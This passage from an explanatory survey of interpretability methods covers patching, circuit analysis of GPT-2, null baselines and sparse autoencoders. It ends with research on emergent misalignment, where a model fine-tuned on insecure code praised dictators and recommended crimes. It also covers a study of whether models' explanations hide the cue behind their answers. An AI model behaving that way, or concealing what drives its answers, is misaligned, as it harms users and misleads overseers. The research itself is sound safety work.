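Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If patching one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises the logit difference to 1, the effect is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so that head restores half of the gap between the two runs. If patching another head lowers the logit difference to −2.6, the effect is −0.1, so that head's clean activation pushes slightly towards the wrong answer. The effects of different components need not add up to 1, because two components on the same route may each restore most of the gap.

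The choice of prompts determines which components activation patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping one landmark for another locates the components that deal with landmarks, while swapping an English prompt for its Italian translation locates those that deal with language. Neither swap would reveal a component whose only role is to indicate that the answer should be a place, because it does the same thing in both runs.

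### Necessary and sufficient parts

Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree, using an imaginary circuit in which component C depends on A and B:

| How C works | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Corrupt only A in a clean run |
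|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | The behaviour fails |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that A plays no part.

A component can also pass a sufficiency test when it is only part of the mechanism. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then a neuron responds to the pair by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation alone restores the answer, because that activation already reflects the information the head copied.

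### Testing the whole hypothesis

Patching components one at a time identifies parts involved in a behaviour, but it doesn't test whether those parts, carrying the information the hypothesis assigns to them, are enough to produce it. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests this by replacing every activation that the hypothesis implies can be replaced without changing the behaviour.

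Heimersheim and Nanda outline how this would work for the Nobel circuit. Researchers first replace everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from unrelated text, then replace parts of the circuit itself. If the head carries only the word "Nobel", its output from a prompt where another word follows "Nobel" should work equally well. If the neuron's other input carries only "Peace", researchers can take it from a prompt where a different word comes before "Peace". If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "Prize" after these replacements. If it doesn't, either the circuit lacks a part or some part carries more information than hypothesized.

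An interchange intervention is the same operation as activation patching, but researchers compare its result with the prediction of an explicit causal model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe their procedure in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They write a small program that would solve the task and match each of its variables to a place in the network. They then swap a variable's value between two prompts in the program, swap the matching activation in the network, and check whether the program and the network give the same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they agree.

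An accuracy of 100% would mean that the program describes the network faithfully under the swaps tested, but how much this explains depends on the program. As Wu and colleagues note, a program that only returns the answer will match any network that returns the answer.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known attempt to answer all four questions for a real language model is Wang, Variengien and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

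The simplest way to do the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together do roughly this. Three classes do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and record where the first one was.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" is for the subject, John) pass this on to the end of the sentence, and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
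- Name mover heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, give the model another way to detect the repeated name. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers mostly take over when the ordinary name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections alone. They then tested what each class of head does. They calculated what each name mover head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals from the S-inhibition heads, the identity of the repeated name and its position, and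 found that position mattered more.

They judged the whole circuit by several criteria, including faithfulness, or whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. To test this, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

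Another criterion is completeness, which means that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the full model should leave the two performing alike. This was the case when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class. But when they searched for sets that would produce the largest gap, adding one head at a time, they found some that left a gap in logit difference of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model. This is nearly as large as the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete.

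A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness alone isn't enough. It left out the negative and backup heads, among others, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But it did much worse than the 26-head circuit in tests that removed whole classes of heads. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that leaving out components that hurt performance can make a partial circuit look like a full account.

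If the model depends on detecting a repeated name, as the account says, repeating the other name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this new prediction by inserting sentences like "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

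Later experiments support the broad account but complicate it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a single direction in the residual stream that carries the position signal, and confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to it. Changing the activations along this direction made the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that two of the S-inhibition heads mattered most in their layer, but the two together gave an interchange intervention accuracy below 20%, and the signal seemed to be spread across all the heads in that layer. The original study left the feed-forward blocks largely unexplained, although removing all those after the first layer stops the model from doing the task.

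### When the result depends on how you measure

Different ways of corrupting a prompt can lead researchers to different mechanisms. An influential study by Meng and colleagues added random noise to the model's numerical representation of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored activations to see which ones helped the model recall the fact. The results suggested that the feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers were responsible. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, both by adding noise and by swapping in a similar subject. With noise, the effect of restoring activations peaked clearly around layer 16, at two to five times the height of the peak with swapping.

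Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state that didn't occur in training, so that parts of it stop working normally. They found some evidence for this in the indirect-object circuit. On clean sentences, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then had a normalised effect of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 when the researchers corrupted the prompt by swapping names instead. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that all results from noise are wrong. But a researcher who used only noise would have underestimated the S-inhibition heads, which fully restored the answer after the name swap.

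The choice of measure can also change the result. After swapping names, Zhang and Nanda detected one of the negative name movers when they measured the logit difference, but not when they measured the probability of the right name. The swap had already reduced that probability to 3%, so a harmful head could hardly lower it further. Logit difference avoids this problem, but Heimersheim and Nanda explain that it can mislead when a patch merely damages the model. The damage can make the model less confident in the wrong answer, which raises the logit difference as if the patch had helped restore the right one. They recommend computing several measures and checking the logit of each answer separately.

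Accuracy figures can mislead when studies score answers differently. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of indirect-object sentences right, far below the 99.3% in the original study. The original study checked only whether the model ranked the correct name above the other name, whereas the newer paper may also count any other word as a mistake.

Tests of a mechanism sometimes disagree because corrupting different words traces different information. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence. Neither result is a mistake unless somebody presents it as the full list of the mechanism's parts.

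### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They disabled all the name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun copying the name instead. A researcher running an ordinary ablation study would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

They suggested that dropout was the cause, because a model trained with units randomly missing might learn backups for them, but they left the question to later work. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout might still contribute in GPT-2, but it isn't necessary for the effect.

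Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They first calculated a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. They then replaced the output with one from unrelated text and compared the change in this direct effect with the change in the final logit:

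self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

For example, if an attention head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

When an attention head was removed, models of several families and sizes compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalization step rather than from other heads or neurons taking over. Before producing logits, a Transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the other components' contributions.

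Ablation can underestimate what a component normally does, because other components may take over its role. Comparing the result with the component's direct effect helps reveal this, as does ablating possible substitutes at the same time. Whether the substitutes belong in the explanation depends on what is being explained. An attention head that acts only when another component is ablated helps explain why the model is robust, but not how it normally completes a sentence.

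### A direction the model doesn't normally use

Information in a neural network often lies along a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted combination of many numbers, and not in any single unit. Researchers can patch one direction and leave the rest alone. If a and b are the activations from two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

b + (a·v − b·v)v

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes

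output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is always x, and it comes through the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the network runs on 1, with activations patched in from a run on 5. Patching the third number changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Patching along the diagonal between the first and second numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first number, which has no effect on the output, and uses it to switch on the second, which is normally inactive. Lin and Liu list the absence of such routes among the assumptions behind activation patching.

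Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but the original study had found that it contributed little. Makelov's team searched for the position signal in this block and in the residual stream just after it. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

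| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its "disconnected" part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, the disconnected part is the part that the block's output weights cancel, so it can't affect the output by itself. Removing it eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the name movers don't read, and the direction there passed both tests. The researchers could even find an effective direction in the feed-forward block after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so a direction can be effective even if the model didn't learn it.

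Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in their published reply. They applied the same test to the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that direction is also disconnected, meaning that the output weights cancel it. Removing that part and patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This 80% loss of the effect shows that a sound explanation can fail the test.

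Wu and colleagues also objected to how the effect was measured. The patch in the feed-forward block lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size matters, since several components usually contribute to the same task and three such shifts would change the answer.

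The reply is right that removing the disconnected part isn't enough to settle the question. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in their toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden numbers lets the two routes swap roles. But the reply doesn't account for the results in GPT-2, where patching the whole block didn't change the answer and patching along a direction worked even with random weights. Makelov and colleagues accept that the block might contain two signals that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely because the same would have to be true of almost every feed-forward block between two communicating components.

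The two groups agree more than they appear to. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block, and concluded that the block carries hardly any information about position. A researcher who finds a promising direction can check it by also patching the whole component and identifying which earlier parts of the model write to the direction and which later parts read it.

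Makelov and colleagues report the same pattern for facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and use it to explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store. This evidence is weaker because, as Wu and colleagues point out, Makelov's team derived each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so it may fit only that pair.

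### Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If "Potter" came after "Harry" earlier in a text, the head raises the logit of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that these heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights.

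Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. A larger difference means the model makes better use of the earlier text. In small models, this difference appeared during training at about the same time as the induction heads, and removing the heads reduced it. Oddly, removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning by this measure. They suggested that removing those heads damaged the model's ordinary predictions, which left more for the context to improve.

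Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads explain that ability too. The other candidates were function vector heads, whose activations seem to carry a compact description of the task. To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, patched in a head's average activation from intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

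They studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In each one, they ablated between 1% and 20% of the attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, giving the model ten examples each time. They compared the results with those from ablating random heads.

In the first ablations, removing induction heads reduced accuracy, though less than removing function vector heads did. Few heads were in the top 2% for both kinds, but in most models the leading function vector heads also scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads. Because of this overlap, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations, this time keeping the top function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and keeping the top induction heads when they removed function vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced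 accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially.

The same ablations gave a different result on the older measure, the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference shrank as the models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure is the main reason for the conflict with earlier work. Model size also matters, since the two kinds of head had similar effects on learning from examples in their smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

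The original finding therefore still holds for the phenomenon that Olsson and colleagues measured, but it does not extend to learning tasks from examples in larger models. Both groups of researchers ablated induction heads and saw real effects. The later study distinguished two phenomena that shared a name, and two kinds of head that tend to resemble each other.

Induction heads may still help to explain how models acquire the ability. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but none became induction heads later. Accuracy on the tasks also began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before there were function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps models develop the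 more complex mechanism. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training, rather than ablating them in a finished model, and checking whether function vector heads still develop. Yin and Steinhardt leave that experiment to future work.

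## Ruling out chance and rival explanations

The more explanations researchers try, the greater the risk that they settle on a wrong one, and a neural network has a great many possible explanations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of them. Researchers can also vary the prompts, the directions and the measure of success. If they search enough, they will probably find some combination that fits almost any account of what the model does.

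Testing many parts of a system is likely to turn up some correlations by chance. In a famous neuroscience example from 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the photographs. It had tested each of a very large number of small blocks in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in twenty finds a correlation where none exists. Someone who checked all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small for a correlation with whether a prompt was written on a Tuesday could expect to find about seven.

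*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake on BERT, an older Google language model, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. This network had learned nothing, yet some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative. A standard correction for the number of tests removes results like these, but it doesn't help when a score is far above chance and an untrained network scores nearly as high.

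### Null baselines

A null baseline is the score an explanation method gets when there is no real mechanism to find. Researchers usually measure it by applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights.

A probe can score well on a random network because the input already contains much of the information. For example, reviews containing the word "awful" are mostly negative. Random layers scramble the numbers that represent "awful" and "wonderful", but the two words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. Comparing the probe only with guessing therefore credits the model with information that was already in the text.

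*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. If researchers make B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose researchers claim that one layer of a language model computes whether an email is a complaint, because a probe on that layer classifies 88% of emails correctly and guessing would get 50%. They then randomise the network's weights 20 times and train a new probe each time. These probes average 84%, and two of them reach 88% or more. The original probe is 38 points better than guessing but only 4 points better than the average probe on a random network. Counting the original, 3 of the 21 probes score at least 88%, so p is 3/21, or 0.14. This is weak evidence that training gave the layer its information about complaints.

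If all the random networks had scored between 83% and 85%, p would have been 1/21, or 0.048, and the researchers could reasonably have said that training contributed something. But training would have contributed only about 4 of the 38 points, so a mechanism learned in training could account for no more than that.

The same paper trained probes for the sentiment of film reviews on every layer of the real BERT and on 100 randomised versions. Every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin. The later layers were beginning to outscore the random networks, but the test couldn't distinguish any layer of the real model from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers could be distinguished from them.

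Some findings pass this test. Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The random networks kept the model's trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers it starts from for each token. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings and, by the end of the network, clearly better than the random layers. So the model does seem to build up some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

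A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, but the researchers have not shown that training those layers put it there. The null also has to suit the claim. The paper lists random rotation of the activations as one option. This would be a good check on a claim about single units, but it would be useless for a linear probe because the probe could learn the rotated directions as easily as the original ones.

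### Sparse autoencoders and untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as a sum of learned directions, called features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Only a few of the multipliers z are above zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each direction d stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or DNA sequences. There are often tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model describe each one from the passages that activate it. They then score the description by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

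Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. They trained the autoencoders for both kinds of transformer. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random transformers overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

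The scoring procedure can produce low scores. In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so a token never had the same embedding twice. Scores then fell almost to chance. The autoencoders apparently need some regularity in the input to score well, but the transformer needn't have learned anything from it.

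Heap and colleagues did find a difference between random and trained transformers that the scores did not reflect. A typical feature in a random transformer was active on one token or a handful, while features in trained transformers were active on more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. A simple feature can score as well as an abstract one because a description such as "active on the word 'river'" is easy to get right. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve sparse structure already in language, or add to it. They found some support for both ideas in toy models and left the choice between them to future work.

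A random transformer tests whether the features depend on what the transformer learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested instead whether they depend on what the autoencoder learned. They kept the trained transformer and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values:

| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
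| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An interpretability score of 0.90 is less impressive next to a baseline score of 0.87. However, one of the three baselines is less random than it sounds. Its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. A direction trained this way can have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful one, whereas two random directions in a space this large have a similarity close to zero.

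Their experiment on artificial data is more informative because they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They generated activations from 3,200 features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on those activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, primarily the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data.

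### Controls that carry no information about the variable

A random network is too blunt a control for a claim that a trained model uses one particular piece of information. Changing a model's activations can alter its output simply by disturbing it. To find out whether the information itself matters, researchers need a control that disturbs the model just as much but carries no information about the variable in question. The evidence is then the difference between the two effects:

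specific effect = effect of the target intervention − effect of the matched control

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used this standard to study whether language models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain it afterwards. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence attributing a wrong option to an expert. In the three main models, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. This low rate doesn't answer the question, because a model might use the cue without mentioning it.

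One experiment looked for a small group of components that carried the cue's effect on the explanation. In preliminary work on the answers, which used a different kind of cue, 24 of 476 components had recovered 91% of the effect. This was 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers recovered. For the explanations, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but 1.85 on another, below the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh required. A few components stood out, but so would any components that matter for writing fluent text in general.

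In another experiment, the researchers patched activations from the moment of answering into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's next-word predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the cue said the expert had chosen a different option shifted them by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the cue named.

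The largest effect of the cue appeared in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Eftekharizadeh found directions in its activations that predicted almost perfectly which option the cue named. Erasing this information shifted the explanation only 0.28% as much as changing the cue did, but the effect was statistically clear and larger than that of random directions with the same typical geometry.

The stricter control used directions fitted in the same way, but after scrambling the record of which cue named which option. Erasing these directions produced 61–76% of the original effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that the control had to produce reliably less than half of that effect. Subtracting the control's effect leaves about 0.1% of the effect of changing the cue.

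A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test on one kind of intervention. But directions of unit length don't guarantee edits of equal size. A check showed that the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the scrambled control's and about twelve times as large as the random control's, so the cue direction's larger effect may simply reflect a larger edit. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and the imbalance, without changing the rule.

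These experiments show that the apparent evidence for the models using the cue was not good enough, but they don't show that the models ignored it. The cue was still in the prompt while the model explained its answer, so the model could have read it again directly, and an edit at one later position wouldn't have stopped that. The design also changed which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer at the same time, so even if the evidence had passed the tests, it could not have separated their effects.

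### Many explanations of one small network

An effect can be larger than in every control and still fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a network small enough that they could test every circuit. They trained it with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. Its task was "exclusive or", which means outputting 1 only if exactly one input is 1. Simple logic can do this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

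They first searched for circuits and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logical step such as AND or OR. The circuits had about 536 consistent readings each on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Next they worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for each. They found both, in 159 different placements altogether, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

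The totals exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit with one unnecessary unit added can count as another circuit, and a task with only four possible inputs offers few ways to tell explanations apart. But other networks had the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained many on various logical tasks, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

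It is hard to say what this means for language models. Larger networks offered more candidates, but training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. A language model has vastly more components, but also vastly more behaviour for an explanation to match. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a network that recognises handwritten digits, so the problem isn't confined to logic puzzles. They reasonably argue that anyone who thinks it disappears in much larger models should show why, but their experiments can't show how common it is in those models.

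### When the evidence singles out one explanation

These tests support a group of explanations of the exclusive-or network but can't distinguish between them. Such a group is called an equivalence class, and the explanations in it are not identifiable. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them.

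*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Three circuits give the right output on every ordinary run: A alone, B alone, and both together. Setting the units by hand separates them. This is what each predicts when X is 0:

| | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
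|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network throughout. More data from ordinary runs would never have revealed this. Preferring the simplest explanation would have eliminated the right circuit and left a tie between the two wrong ones.

Here it was obvious which interventions to try. In a language model, researchers may not know where to look, because a backup route may operate only on certain prompts, just as the backup heads in GPT-2 operate only when other heads are missing. Interventions are also less useful for deciding which features an autoencoder should use, since many sets of features can describe the same activations. Researchers then have to restrict which explanations they allow and defend that restriction as an assumption.

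### Features that change with the autoencoder

If sparse autoencoders found a model's own basic units, a larger autoencoder should describe the same units in more detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. In an autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no close match in a smaller one with 768. One of these unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10%, so they carried information it lacked. Between autoencoders of the same size, 94% of features had a close match, which suggests that size caused most of the difference.

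Larger autoencoders also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. Training favours the nine because it rewards using few features at once, even though "blue" and "square" are arguably more basic. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large one and found that it split many of them into such parts. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

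Even autoencoders of the same size may learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features recurred. This is far below Leask's 94%. The type of autoencoder may be part of the reason, since Paulo and Belrose found that an older design, which penalises the total strength of the active features, was more stable than the newer one, which allows a fixed number of them. The two studies also used very different sizes and models.

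### Do explanations need to be unique?

Some researchers and philosophers would answer that several explanations can be true at different levels, and in many cases this is clearly right. For example, "The model discards the repeated name and outputs the other one" and a list of the 26 attention heads involved can both be true of GPT-2. This answer works for explanations that address different questions, or the same question in more or less detail.

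This reply doesn't work for the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, because they kept the question and the level of detail the same. At a single level of detail, two algorithms with different intermediate steps are different accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer. Sometimes both accounts are true because the network has two routes, as in the example with A and B, but then "A produces the output" is true only if it doesn't mean "A alone". Authors who rely on this reply can't call their finding "the" mechanism, and they need to explain how the different accounts fit together.

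The more practical reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one that fits. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose describe an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of what the model truly uses. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's team answered the charge of an "interpretability illusion" partly with this argument, since their method still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour. If a researcher claims only that an explanation is useful, rival explanations that predict the same things don't undermine that claim.

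The drawback is that success under the tested conditions no longer gives much assurance about new ones. Someone who believed that unit A alone produced the output would predict every ordinary run correctly. But if they disabled A to stop the behaviour, unit B would still produce it.

Claims of usefulness also need null baselines. In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders with random parts edited facts about as well as fully trained ones, so successful editing was not evidence that the learned features caused the success. A paper can still report that its edits work and list the remaining possible explanations in the last entry on its mechanism card.

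## Competing explanations of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) on a narrow harmful task. Researchers discovered it in 2025 and have since proposed at least five explanations. Most are supported by some evidence from interventions, but several could be true together, so it is hard to work out what each intervention rules out.

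Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers did not mention the security flaws. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

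The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions registered in advance. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley's team picked the eight questions afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour. The discovery left the cause largely unexplained. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original paper referred only vaguely to a "malicious persona" that the model had learned from the code.

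### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, turned the persona idea into a mechanism. (They are a team at OpenAI, not the Wang and colleagues who mapped the circuit in GPT-2 small.) Their account has three steps:

1. During its original training on large amounts of text, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones.
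2. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona, because this makes the bad answers more likely and so lowers the loss.
3. The persona also shapes answers on other subjects, so the model misbehaves there too.

If this is right, different kinds of bad data should raise the same internal features, and changing those features should produce or remove misalignment without further training. To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took the 1,000 features that had risen most, and steered the model with each one. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations h while the model runs:

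h + αd

Ten features stood out. The strongest, called "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

But this feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, which came from a feature for sarcasm. Wang and colleagues call their account a "plausible explanation" and say that understanding how these features interact may require work on circuits.

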